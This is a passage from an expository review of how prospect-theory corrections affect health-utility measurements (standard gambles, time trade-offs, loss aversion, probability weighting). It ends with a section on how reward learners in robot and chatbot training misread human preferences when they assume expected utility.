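In the 2001 experiment, the corrections removed the systematic gap between two question formats about years of life. Researchers have since tried them on chained gambles, health states, time trade-offs and people's rankings of complex options. The corrections usually bring the formats closer together. How much closer depends heavily on the parameters and reference point the analyst assumes.

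### Chained gambles

Oliver (2003), in *The internal consistency of the standard gamble*, tested whether standard gambles give consistent utilities. He interviewed 30 students and graduates in London. Each question offered a sure number of years of life or a treatment that could give more years or fewer, and respondents stated the lowest chance of success they would accept. In a chained question, an outcome the analyst has already measured replaces death as the treatment's bad result. Earlier studies had often found that chained questions give higher utilities than direct ones.

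Loss aversion can produce this pattern, and a correction can then help or do harm. Suppose a person has a λ of 2.25 but does not distort probabilities, and two outcomes have true utilities of 0.5 and 0.25. With death as the bad result, she states chances of 69% and 43%. When the worse outcome replaces death, she states 53% for the better one. Under expected utility, the better outcome then has a utility of 0.69 by the direct question and 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.43 = 0.73 by the chained one. Correcting for loss aversion alone gives 0.50 by both methods. Adding the 1992 weighting functions gives 0.41 and 0.48, a wider gap than before any correction.

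Oliver found something similar in real answers from thirty people. He tried five alternatives to expected utility with the 1992 parameters, and only the one with loss aversion and no probability weighting improved consistency. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result is a reason not to apply the 1992 weighting functions automatically.

The 2004 study by van Osch, Wakker and their colleagues was more favourable, and Lipman and colleagues count it among the successful corrections. Its respondents had nearly linear utility for years of life. If that is typical, the uncorrected time trade-off gives values that are too high, so analysts should not expect a corrected standard gamble to match them.

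### Five formats compared

Bleichrodt and colleagues published a much broader comparison in 2007. They paid 65 economics students in Murcia to attend five sessions at least a week apart, with a different format in each. The questions covered six cases: two health states, each lasting 13, 24 or 38 years. State A involved moderate pain and anxiety and some trouble with walking and self-care. People in state B were also unable to work or study.

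The table shows the median answers for 13 years in state A and the utilities they imply. In every lottery, the losing outcome is death. The last column uses the median parameters the researchers fitted to these students for this case, including a λ of 2.13 and much weaker probability weighting than in 1992.

| Question | Median answer | Expected utility | 1992 parameters | Fitted parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
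| What chance of 13 healthy years is as good as a sure 13 years in A? | 58% | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| How many sure years in A are as good as that chance of 13 healthy years? | 17 years | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| How many healthy years must that chance offer to match a sure 13 years in A? | 17 years | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| What chance of 13 healthy years is as good as a 35% chance of 13 years in A? | 16% | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
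| How many healthy years must a 35% chance offer to match a 35% chance of 13 years in A? | 6 years | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Someone who followed expected utility would have answered 13 years to the second and third questions. Correcting with the 1992 parameters brings the results of the three questions with a sure outcome much closer together. But the results of the two questions without a sure outcome already agreed, and the correction makes them differ. This happens because the 1992 function gives a 16% chance a weight of 0.23, apparently more than these students gave it.

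Five formats give ten pairs to compare in each case, or 60 in all. The table below shows how many pairs differed significantly. The counts for the rival theories come from the 2005 working paper by Bleichrodt and colleagues.

| Theory used to calculate the utilities | Significant differences per case (of 10) | Total (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, every year worth the same | 6 to 9 | 44 |
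| Rank-dependent utility, fitted | 3 to 10 | 40 |
| Disappointment theory, fitted | 4 to 7 | 35 |
| Prospect theory, 1992 parameters | 4 to 7 | 33 |
| Separate utility function when one option is sure, fitted | 2 to 8 | 27 |
| Prospect theory, fitted | 1 to 4 | 15 |

The fitted version of prospect theory had a large advantage. For each student and each case, the researchers searched for the four parameters that made the five utilities most similar, then applied the medians to everyone. Each search had only five answers for five unknowns, the four parameters and the utility of the health state. The 1992 parameters were not fitted to these answers, so the modest drop from 44 differences to 33 is the fairer measure of what the corrections achieve. A theory in which people value outcomes differently when one option is sure left fewer differences, although its parameters were also fitted.

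The corrections also could not remove the effect of duration on standard gamble answers. The median stated chance for state A rose from 58% for 13 years to 72% for 38 years, though the calculations assume that a state has the same utility however long it lasts. A formula with fixed parameters always converts a higher chance into a higher utility, so the trend remains. The fitted parameters offset part of it by changing with duration, and median loss aversion (λ) for state A, for example, fell from 2.13 to 1.84. It is hard to see why people would become less loss averse when a question mentions more years.

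Bleichrodt and colleagues did not feel able to recommend that analysts avoid corrections by always comparing two lotteries. The agreement between the two-lottery formats held if every year of life was worth the same, but disappeared when the team used the curved utility functions that best fitted the students' answers under expected utility. Oliver (2005), in *Testing the internal consistency of the lottery equivalents method using health outcomes*, also found some inconsistency in lottery-equivalence questions, much like that in standard gambles.

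### Predicting rankings and choices

Different formats can give similar utilities that still fail to predict what people want. Abellan-Perpiñan, Bleichrodt and Pinto-Prades (2009), in *The predictive validity of prospect theory versus expected utility*, tested how well utilities predict preferences, with apparently the same 65 students. They excluded 19 who did not always prefer more years to fewer. The others ranked five lotteries printed on cards, and in a later session chose between them in pairs. The researchers then calculated the ranking that each set of utilities predicted.

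The corrected utilities did much better for the lotteries. Prospect theory with corrected standard gambles gave the best prediction for 48% of the students, compared with 22% for uncorrected time trade-offs and 13% for expected utility with uncorrected standard gambles.

Two of the lotteries show why. One offered an even chance of 17 years in state A or immediate death. The other offered six years for certain, with an even chance of spending them in full health or in state B. Under expected utility, using the median standard-gamble answers for 24 years, the first is worth 5.8 healthy years and the second 4.7. Students tended to prefer the second, and many ranked the first last. With the 1992 corrections and weighted probabilities, the values become 2.9 and 3.7, which matches the order in which students tended to rank the two.

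This test mainly supports prospect theory as a description of choice, whereas Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker had proposed using the corrected utilities in an expected-utility calculation to give advice. The distinction doesn't matter in this example, because the corrected utilities with ordinary probabilities give 3.4 and 4.0. But the test did not cover that combination across all the lotteries, and people's choices could hardly show whether it gives better advice.

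The advantage disappeared when the students compared sequences of health states over time. The time trade-off gave the best prediction for 26% of them, the uncorrected standard gamble for 17% and the corrected one for only 4%. For most of the rest, the time trade-off and the uncorrected gamble predicted equally well. The differences in average performance were small and mostly not significant, but the results gave no sign that the corrections helped.

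The students' favourite sequence was 14 years in state A followed by three healthy years. The corrected utilities gave a higher value to nine years in A, four in B and four in full health. Correction lowers the utility of A from 0.68 to 0.40, so one healthy year becomes worth two and a half years in A instead of one and a half. With these utilities, the extra healthy year makes up for the four years in B, the worse state, but most students disagreed.

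One explanation is that the corrections overshoot. Another is that people value health differently when they think about risk and when they think about time, so no single utility predicts their choices in both cases. Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues also saw signs that the students used simpler rules, such as avoiding any risk of death. The lottery rankings fitted best if the students discounted future years at more than 30% a year, but the sequences fitted best with almost no discounting. Whatever the cause, the failure is a problem for health agencies, which multiply utilities by years to calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs).

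### Two formats agree at a low level

In their 2019 experiment, Lipman and colleagues used each student's own measured parameters instead of the 1992 values. The 97 students they analysed imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live, and answered standard gambles and time trade-offs about three health states. The median λ was 2, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 1.00 to 3.52. Probability weighting was mild, with median γ values of 0.92 for gains and 0.84 for losses.

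The correction for the time trade-off works much like the one for the standard gamble. Suppose someone finds T healthy years as good as ten years in poor health, with every year worth the same. If she starts from the ten years, she gains 1 − U in each of the T years and loses U in each of the years she gives up. Her answer means that

T·(1 − U) = λ·(10 − T)·U,

and therefore

U = T / [T + λ·(10 − T)].

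With λ = 2, an answer of seven years gives a utility of 7/13 = 0.54 instead of 0.70. Loss aversion again divides the odds, U/(1 − U), by λ, so it lowers the utilities from both formats in the same way and does little to explain the gap between them.

The average utilities confirm this. The table gives them for the mildest and the most severe of the three health states.

| Correction | Mildest state: standard gamble | Mildest state: time trade-off | Most severe state: standard gamble | Most severe state: time trade-off |
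|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Loss aversion only | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Everything except loss aversion | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Everything | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Everything, using standard formulas for weighting and utility | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

With the full correction, the formats no longer differed significantly for any of the states. Correcting only for loss aversion left the gaps about as large as before. For the mildest state, the other corrections alone would have closed most of the gap, bringing the two formats within about 0.03 of each other at a utility of around 0.63. Adding the correction for loss aversion lowered both to about 0.50. Agreement between these two formats is therefore weak evidence about λ, although λ largely determines how low the corrected utilities are.

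The corrected utilities are low enough to raise doubts. The mildest state, which involves slight problems with walking and everyday activities, has a utility of 0.49, which implies that a year in that state is worth less than six months in full health. The Dutch tariff, a set of utilities based on a national survey, gives the same state 0.876. Most of the difference existed before the correction, and Lipman and colleagues attribute much of it to their sample of young, healthy students. But the correction made it larger, and they call for further checks on the corrected values.

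An extreme case from the 2007 study shows why agreement cannot be the only criterion. When Bleichrodt and colleagues searched a wider set of parameters, they sometimes got implausible values that pushed every utility close to zero. All five formats then agree, but the utilities are useless. They say that agreement suggests but does not prove that a theory is closer to people's true preferences. Disagreement is more informative, because two different utilities for the same outcome cannot both be right.

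For the last row of the table, the researchers fitted the 1992 weighting formula and a power function to each student's answers, and the gaps stayed at about 0.1. The successful version joined each student's measured points with straight lines. This is a further difficulty, because whether the correction worked depended on which of two reasonable methods was used to draw a curve through the same answers.

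### What respondents changed themselves

Another way to test a correction is to ask respondents whether they agree with it. In *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022) interviewed 150 members of the Dutch public about six health states. After the time trade-offs, the interviewer showed respondents the utility each answer implied and explained how health agencies use such numbers. Respondents could then move a slider to a different value between −1 and 1.

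The study included states that some people consider worse than death, which need a different question. It offers ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state, and asks how many healthy years alone would be equally good. If someone answers four, she would give up six healthy years to avoid ten bad ones, so the state has a utility of −0.6. The researchers corrected these answers under two assumptions about the reference point. The averages were as follows:

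| Health state | Original answer | After respondents' revisions | Corrected, starting from the full 20 years | Corrected, starting from ten healthy years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.09 | −0.32 |
| 5 | −0.21 | −0.15 | −0.47 | −1.88 |
| 6 (worst) | −0.68 | −0.72 | −0.94 | −3.41 |

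For five of the six states, more respondents lowered the utility than raised it, which is some evidence that people would accept the general direction of the correction. However, between 38% and 69% of respondents left the utility unchanged, depending on the state. For state 5, more people raised the utility than lowered it (44 against 31), and the average utility rose for states 4 and 5.

The revisions were also much smaller than the corrections. For the second state, respondents lowered the average by 0.04, while the formulas lowered it by 0.10 or 0.13. The corrections may go too far, or respondents may have adjusted too little, because people tend to stay close to a number they see on a slider and this slider did not let them go below −1. Lipman and colleagues leave open which of the three sets of utilities represents people's judgements best.

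### How much depends on the reference point

For the worst state, the two corrected averages are −0.94 and −3.41, though both use the same answers and the same measurements of loss aversion. They differ because they assume different reference points. If the person who answered four years starts from the full 20 years, giving up the healthy years and escaping the bad ones both count as losses, so λ cancels and the utility stays at −0.6. If she starts from ten healthy years, only the six years she gives up count as a loss, and a λ of 2 doubles the utility to −1.2. Lipman and colleagues doubt that people see escaping a terrible state as a loss, but nobody had studied which reference point people use in this question. A few respondents with very high estimates of λ probably account for much of the −3.41 average, since the standard deviation was 7.8.

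The problem is smaller but still serious in an ordinary standard gamble. With the 1992 parameters, a stated chance of 75% gives a utility of 0.46 if the respondent starts from the sure outcome, 0.57 if she starts from death and 0.71 if she starts from full health. This range is twice the gap between standard gambles and time trade-offs that the corrections are meant to remove. Lipman and colleagues note that some people seem to start from full health.

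In 2007, Bleichrodt and colleagues tried other reference points for the formats where the reference point was unclear, and reported that these fitted far worse. This is some evidence for their assumptions, but it means that, as in 2001, the same answers are used both to choose the reference point and to test the corrections. The think-aloud method that van Osch and colleagues used for survival gambles avoids this circularity because it does not depend on the utilities.

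### Average or personal parameters

Differences in λ between people matter as much for the time trade-off as for the standard gamble. If two students at the 25th and 75th percentiles of λ in the 2019 data both give up three of ten years, their corrected utilities are 0.70 and 0.40.

Van der Pol and Roux (2005), in *Time preference bias in Time Trade Off*, found that a related correction, for valuing later years less, can do harm when it uses average values. They checked whether people give up the same proportion of their remaining life whatever its length. People did so before correction, and the pattern held when the researchers corrected the answers with each person's own discount rate, but not when they used standard rates. Van der Pol and Roux advise against using standard rates.

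A personal λ is only useful if it measures something stable, though. Lipman and colleagues measured it twice in 2022, once with ten further years of life as the reference point and once with 20. The medians were close (2.00 and 1.88), but only 75% of respondents fell into the same category (loss averse, neutral or the reverse) both times, compared with 60% expected by chance. Some of the variation between people is therefore probably measurement error, and a correction based on one short measurement carries this error into the utility.

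An analyst also cannot estimate a person's λ from age, sex, education, income or religion, none of which predicted it. For the average utility of a large group, a λ of about 2 is a reasonable starting point, because the 2019 and 2022 medians were both close to that. For a single patient, the analyst would need several measurements and should check whether the recommendation changes across the plausible range of λ.

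### Use in official valuations

In 2022 the standard procedure for valuing health states still did not correct these biases. Researchers in many countries use time trade-offs to value the states of the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about five aspects of health. The procedure gives every year equal value and makes no adjustment for loss aversion. British and Dutch authorities recommend the EQ-5D for deciding which treatments to fund.

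In 2022, Lipman and colleagues tried to bring the corrections closer to official use by testing them with members of the public, severe health states and the standard interview. They showed that applying the corrections this way is feasible, but the interviews took about an hour, each extra measurement added error, and the corrected utilities had no lower limit. They conclude that whether and how to correct for loss aversion remains an open question.

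In the 2019 sample, the full correction lowered the time trade-off utility of the mildest state from 0.67 to 0.49. Curing someone of it for a year would then be worth 0.51 QALYs instead of 0.33, and an extra year of life in that state would be worth 0.49 instead of 0.67. An agency that adopted the corrections would therefore spend more on relieving mild illness and less on extending the lives of people who have it.

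## Is prospect theory the right model of the errors, and are they errors?

An analyst who corrects answers with prospect theory assumes that people weight probabilities and losses as the theory describes, and that doing so is a mistake. Several experiments cast doubt on the first assumption. Some philosophers and economists also argue that at least some of this behaviour is not a mistake. If they are right, a correction could remove something the client has good reason to care about.

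### Do weights depend on rank?

Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested directly whether an outcome's weight depends on its rank. One of their lotteries gave a 40% chance of a prize X, a 30% chance of $24 and a 30% chance of $18. They offered to raise the $24 prize to $29 and measured how far they could cut the $18 prize in return before the subject preferred the original lottery. They repeated the question with other values of X.

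X is the same in both options, so it should not affect the answer under expected utility, but it should under rank-dependent weighting because $24 is the middle prize when X is $30 and the best prize when X is $23. The 1992 weighting function gives $24 a weight of w(0.7) − w(0.4) = 0.16 as the middle prize and w(0.3) = 0.32 as the best one, while the weight of $18 stays at 0.47. If utility is proportional to money, lowering X from $30 to $23 should nearly double the acceptable cut, from about $1.80 to $3.40.

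The average cut was almost the same when X was the best prize ($4.34) as when it was in the middle ($4.32). Across three sets of probabilities the change stayed within 3%, while conventional estimates of the weighting function predicted changes of 22% to 46%. Yet when the experimenters varied the probabilities and kept the ranking fixed, the subjects' answers implied a clearly curved weighting function. Cumulative prospect theory cannot explain both results.

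Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that weights depend on probability alone, and that people also dislike lotteries with many outcomes. In a further experiment, they split one prize into two almost equal prizes. Weights based on probability alone would make the split lottery more attractive, but its cash value fell sharply.

Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, objects that a difference of a few dollars gave subjects little reason to think. Ramsey had warned that people may not bother about trifles. Subjects may also have ignored X because it appeared on both sides. Wakker cites a 2007 experiment that avoided these problems, with differences of at least €20, and mostly supported rank dependence. He also gives a more extreme example of the absurdities of weighting each probability separately. With the 1992 function, this method gives a value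 of €6.90 to a lottery with 99 prizes barely above €1, each with a 1% chance, and a 1% chance of nothing.

Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, repeated the test with almost 700 people in seven conditions. They trained participants by having them draw from each lottery 18 times, multiplied the prizes by up to 16, and added questions in which the two options had no prize in common. The average cut, rescaled to a $5 improvement, was $4.47 when X was the worst prize, $4.34 when it was in the middle and $4.39 when it was the best. In the condition with the largest real improvement ($20), the ranking seemed to matter, but in the opposite direction to the prediction. Small stakes are therefore unlikely to explain the results, although the largest amounts were hypothetical.

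Older data do not settle the dispute, because most estimates of the weighting function come from lotteries with two outcomes. *Supplement to “On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory”* (Bernheim and Sprenger, 2020) shows that a researcher can explain people's answers about such lotteries with or without rank dependence, depending on the utility function the researcher assumes.

### What survives without rank dependence

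The trade-off method would still work, because its derivation requires only that the event's weight stay constant. If weights depend on probability alone, heads has the same weight in every question and still cancels. The gauge outcomes would no longer have to lie on one side of the sequence. A dislike of lotteries with many outcomes would cancel too, since both options in a trade-off question have two outcomes. The analyst would only have to avoid starting the sequence at a gauge outcome, because one of the lotteries could then be a sure thing.

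The 2001 correction formulas would also keep their form, because they apply to lotteries with at most one gain and one loss and so don't rely on ranking the outcomes. But they do rely on comparisons between a lottery and a sure outcome, and a dislike of complicated options would favour the sure outcome in a way that no weighting function captures. The midweight method would have a more serious problem, because it uses lotteries with three outcomes and derives its equation from rank-dependent weights.

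### Do people treat framed losses as losses?

Losing $35 from a gift of $70 leaves a person with the same amount as winning $35 from nothing. Prospect theory predicts that people will react differently to the two if they think of the first as a loss. Harrison and Swarthout (2016) tested this in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* by giving 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students 100 choices each between lotteries for real money. In 32 of the choices, students received an endowment and could lose some of it. Most behaved as if only the net payment mattered. Rank-dependent utility, which has no loss aversion, described the choices best. Prospect theory did better when students had earned the endowment, but still came second.

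This is a problem for the correction of standard gambles. If a respondent looks at net outcomes, as most of these students did, all her outcomes are gains and λ should not appear in the formula. But not everyone can be looking at net outcomes, because rank-dependent utility explains neither the gap between probability-equivalence and certainty-equivalence answers nor the behaviour of Sprenger's students.

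Other sceptics conclude that loss aversion disappears when the stakes are small. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* (2023) replies that sceptics such as Ert and Erev rely on a definition of loss aversion that suits the 1979 theory but not the 1992 version, in which a person's reaction to a fair bet also depends on how she weights the chances of gains and losses. Suppose her utility is linear and she gives a 50% chance of a gain a weight of 0.5 but a 50% chance of a loss a weight of only 0.4. She will be indifferent to a coin toss for $10 even if she is loss averse, with a λ of 1.25, because 0.5 × 10 = 1.25 × 0.4 × 10. Conversely, with the 1992 weights and no loss aversion, she would want a possible win of about $10.80 to risk losing $10.

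The average λ is uncertain even when researchers pool many studies. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of about 1.96. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2024), in *A meta-analysis of loss aversion in risky contexts*, fitted prospect theory to the raw data of a much smaller set of studies and found about 1.3. For a stated chance of 75%, the correction with the 1992 weights lowers the utility from 0.75 to 0.50 if λ is 1.96, and to 0.60 if λ is 1.3.

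### Risk or complexity?

People might also misjudge lotteries because lotteries are hard to evaluate, rather than because of any attitude to risk. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) separated these two explanations in an experiment. Subjects saw 100 boxes of money, such as 90 boxes with $25 and ten empty ones. In the lottery version, the experimenter would pay the contents of one random box. In the "mirror" version, the experimenter would pay the average of all the boxes. That is $22.50 for certain, so anyone who understands the mirror should value it at exactly that amount.

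The 184 subjects in the main experiment overvalued unlikely gains and undervalued likely ones in both the lotteries and the mirrors, and did the reverse for losses. This pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns more in the lotteries also tended to show them more in the mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like probability weighting and loss aversion consists of mistakes in valuing complicated things.

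But the mirrors confused many people. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, found that 75% of the subjects made at least one error in the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median subject valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. A post on the research blog Data Colada adds that 21% of the subjects gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

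Careless answers can look like probability weighting. A 10% chance of $25 is worth $2.50 on average, so someone who picks at random from a list of amounts between $0 and $25 will usually value it too highly. With a 90% chance, a random pick will usually be too low. Direct choices between a lottery and a sure amount do not have this problem, because random answers only push the results towards an even split.

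Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, points out that the pattern remains in the average valuations of people who made no comprehension errors. These findings are compatible because the typical careful subject valued the mirrors correctly, while a minority made mistakes, mostly in the direction prospect theory predicts.

A larger set of experiments supports the critics. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports over 74,000 decisions from more than 4,000 people. In some tasks, a person maximizing the payment would have chosen the "safe" option half the time. In a version modelled on Oprea's, people who had passed every comprehension question chose it 49% of the time when there was no risk and 81% of the time when there was. Those who had made errors chose it 58% and 75% of the time. The apparent caution in the riskless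 tasks came mainly from people who mistook them for risky ones. These results remove much of the reason to blame caution about real lotteries on bad arithmetic. They do not prove that such caution is sensible, and the experiments concerned small gains and the certainty effect, not loss aversion.

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, thinks the mirrors can show such patterns if researchers design them well. He denies that this would count against prospect theory, because Kahneman and Tversky derived the theory from general principles of perception, such as that people notice changes in temperature more than the temperature itself. Complexity would then help to explain probability weighting, not replace it. The disagreement matters less to an analyst, since Oprea and Wakker both think that advice should leave these patterns out.

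The cause still affects which remedy works. The trade-off method removes a distortion that acts as a constant weight, but not one that pulls answers towards the middle of a list. Suppose someone has linear utility, so that starting from $100 each answer should be $50 above the last, but each answer moves a tenth of the way towards $250, the middle of the list. She will name $160, $214 and $263. Her steps shrink from $60 to $54 to $49, so the analyst will wrongly conclude that each extra dollar is worth more to her than the last.

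### Can weighting be rational?

Wakker and his co-authors treat expected utility as the standard of rational choice and probability weighting as a bias. One argument for this standard is that the outcomes of a lottery never occur together. Milk can make coffee more enjoyable because people drink them together. But someone who wins $100 on heads does not also get the tails prize, so it is hard to see how the tails prize could change the value of the $100.

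Allais rejected this reasoning in the 1950s. He thought that a rational person could care about the spread of the possible utilities as well as their average. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a similar view in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), with a rule called risk-weighted expected utility. If x is the better of two outcomes, the value of the lottery is

REU(x, p; y) = u(y) + r(p)·[u(x) − u(y)].

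The person is sure of getting at least u(y), and r(p) is the weight she gives to a chance p of doing better. If r(p) = p, the rule is expected utility. If r(p) = p², she is cautious and gives an even chance of an improvement a weight of only 1/4.

Mathematically this is rank-dependent utility with r in place of w+, but Buchak interprets it differently. The cautious person knows that the coin is fair but cares more about what she is guaranteed than about what she might gain. Given Köbberling and Wakker's theorem, critics of expected utility must explain why the size of an improvement should depend on where it occurs. On this interpretation, Buchak can answer that an improvement to the worst outcome raises the guaranteed minimum, while an equal improvement to the best outcome does not.

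Repeating a decision gives a good reason to maximize the average outcome, because someone who takes thousands of similar gambles will end up close to it. A patient who has one operation gets only one outcome, so it is less obvious that she should care about the average.

Critics reply that such a person may abandon her own plans. A money manager might take the safe $25,000 in the first of Tversky and Kahneman's choices and the chance of $75,000 in the second. Suppose that before the second choice pays out, she learns that the index will rise by at least 30 points. She now faces a choice between a sure $25,000 and a gamble, just as she would in the first choice after the same news. If certainty appeals to her, she will want to switch to the $25,000, even though her plan already allowed for this news. Defenders of Buchak's view can answer that she may foresee the change and plan around it,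 or stick to her original choice. Critics see the need to do either as a sign that something is wrong.

### What the trade-off method leaves out

Suppose a client follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² and values every dollar equally. An analyst measures her utility with a fair coin, gauge outcomes of $20 and $40 and a starting outcome of $100. Her first answer solves

0.25·(x1 − 100) = 0.75·(40 − 20),

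so x1 = $160. Her next answers are $220 and $280. The equal steps correctly show that her utility is linear.

She then has to choose between a sure $150 and an even chance of $280 or $100. The gamble has an average payoff of $190, so an analyst who uses her measured utilities in an expected-utility calculation will recommend it. By her own rule, the gamble is worth only 100 + 0.25 × 180 = $145, and she should keep the $150. The method measured u without error, but u does not capture her attitude to risk, so the recommendation overrides it.

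The analyst can find the probability weight, r(0.5) = 0.25, with one certainty-equivalence question. Wakker would call this weight a bias and discard it, while Buchak would use it in the recommendation. We cannot tell from choices alone who is right, because both interpretations predict the same choices.

Checking whether measured weights are stable can help separate errors from a considered attitude to risk, which should not depend on how the question is asked. Measured weights often vary with the method. The 1992 estimates give small chances too much weight, while measurements with van de Kuilen and Wakker's midweight method showed too little. In Oprea's experiments, switching from lists of choices to a different way of stating values changed the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did. So even someone who accepts Buchak's theory should not treat every measured weight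 as a client's r. It would be safer to show the client the gamble and the recommendation, and ask whether she still wants to refuse after thinking about it. A standard correction is applied without asking her, so it removes her caution along with the noise.

### Is loss aversion a mistake?

The corrections assume that a respondent's extra dislike of losses is a mistake, and so remove it. That assumption is plausible if an outcome counts as a loss only because of how the question is framed, since describing the same outcomes as gains could then change her answer.

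A patient who can walk may suffer more from losing that ability than another patient would benefit from gaining it. If so, the suffering is part of the outcome, and a correction that divides by the loss-aversion coefficient λ would remove a real harm from the estimated utilities. Expected utility can account for the suffering by treating "unable to walk" and "unable to walk after years of walking" as different outcomes.

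People may still overestimate how much a loss will hurt. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, compared how people predicted they would feel about the outcomes of small gambles with how they felt afterwards. Participants expected losses to have more emotional impact than equal gains, but the losses they experienced did not. To that extent, loss aversion is a misjudgement and the correction is right to remove it. However, results from small gambles are weak evidence about losses of health, which can affect people for years.

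In many standard gambles the possible loss is death, and the patient would not be alive to regret it. She may still dread the operation beforehand or worry about her children. An analyst can ask about these concerns and include them in the description of the outcomes, so that they count as much as she thinks they should. If they are left in the loss-aversion parameter λ, the correction removes them using an average estimated from other people's choices about money.

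## What does a reward learner get wrong when it assumes expected utility?

Engineers who build robots and chatbots often want them to act on what people value but, like decision analysts, cannot write those values down as a formula. Many use a reward learner, a machine-learning system that infers a numerical reward function from human choices or ratings. A second training stage, reinforcement learning, then searches for the behaviour with the highest average reward. The reward serves as the utility in an expected-utility calculation, so any bias in it affects how the system behaves.

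### From comparisons to rewards

Most reward learners use pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks the one she prefers. The standard way to interpret her choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the chance that she picks A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)])),

where r is the reward. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. The learner searches for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. Economists have long used the same model under the name "binary logit", as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it a useful approximation that often works well.

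If people never made mistakes, their choices between sure outcomes would reveal only a ranking. The Bradley–Terry model estimates differences in reward from how often people make mistakes. If people pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 95% of the time, the model estimates that the reward gap between B and C is about three times the gap between A and B. This relies on the strong assumption that more consistent choices mean a larger gap in reward, when people may agree only because the difference is easy to see. For example, a spelling mistake can produce more consistent choices than a subtle error in medical advice, even though the medical error matters more.

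The data also usually come from many people. If 73% of them firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, the model learns the same reward gap between A and B as it would from one hesitant person who chooses A 73% of the time. The resulting score depends partly on who answered and how the engineers combined the answers, so it is not a neutral "human preference", as the economics survey warns.

### Comparing finished responses

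When someone compares two finished answers from a chatbot, she can read both of them. There is no stated lottery, so probability weighting does not enter. (An answer that recommends a risky operation may still make her think about the odds.)

Reference points can matter, however. Suppose she expects a certain quality, and three answers are worth 1, 0 and −1 relative to it. If her choices reflect a loss-aversion coefficient λ of 2.25, the learner will record 1, 0 and −2.25. The ranking is still correct, so the error does not affect a system that only picks the best answer. But it does affect a choice between two styles of answering. If one style always gives the middling answer, while the other gives the good answer two times in three and the poor one otherwise, the second is better by her true values (0.33 against 0) but worse by the learned rewards (−0.08 against 0).

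Chatbot training uses averages of this kind. Developers usually maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *KTO*). The best solution multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, training on the true values would multiply the ratio of the poor answer's probability to the middling one's by 0.37. The learned rewards would multiply it by only 0.11.

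### Comparing actions with uncertain results

The bias is easier to see when people compare actions with uncertain results. Suppose a supervisor compares two ways for a warehouse robot to carry a box. Driving slowly causes a short delay, while driving fast has a 1% chance of dropping the box. She finds them equally good and regards both the delay and the dropped box as losses. With the 1992 parameters, a 1% chance of a loss has a weight of 0.04, so a dropped box must be 25 times as bad to her as the delay. A learner that assumes expected utility uses 0.01 instead and infers that a dropped box is 100 times as bad.

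This reward reproduces her answer at 1% but fails at other probabilities. Suppose the floor is wet, so that driving fast has a 10% chance of dropping the box and driving slowly causes a delay five times as long as before. By her true values, the risk is as bad as 2.5 of the original delays, so driving fast is better. She would also choose to drive fast, since the weight of 0.17 makes the risk seem as bad as 4.25 delays. But under the learned reward, the risk is as bad as 10 delays, so the robot drives slowly, contrary to both her values and the choice she would make.

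Loss aversion can make the error larger. If driving slowly is her reference point, driving fast offers a 99% chance of saving time and a 1% chance of a loss. She will then be indifferent between the two speeds if a dropped box is about 10 times as bad as the saved time is good, but the learner will record it as 99 times as bad.

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) tested whether prospect theory predicts people's choices around robots. In one task, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. They could stop and pay a late fee, or accelerate and risk a $500 ticket. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, so that accelerating was better on average. In another task, people chose which tower of cups to build with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 but collapsed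 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Most of the 50 people who answered online preferred the stable tower. Prospect theory fitted the choices in both tasks better than a "noisily rational" model, in which people usually pick the option with the highest average reward.

Kwon and colleagues then had ten people build towers with a real robot arm. When the robot used prospect theory to predict which cup its partner would take, the pair finished faster and the robot got in the way less.

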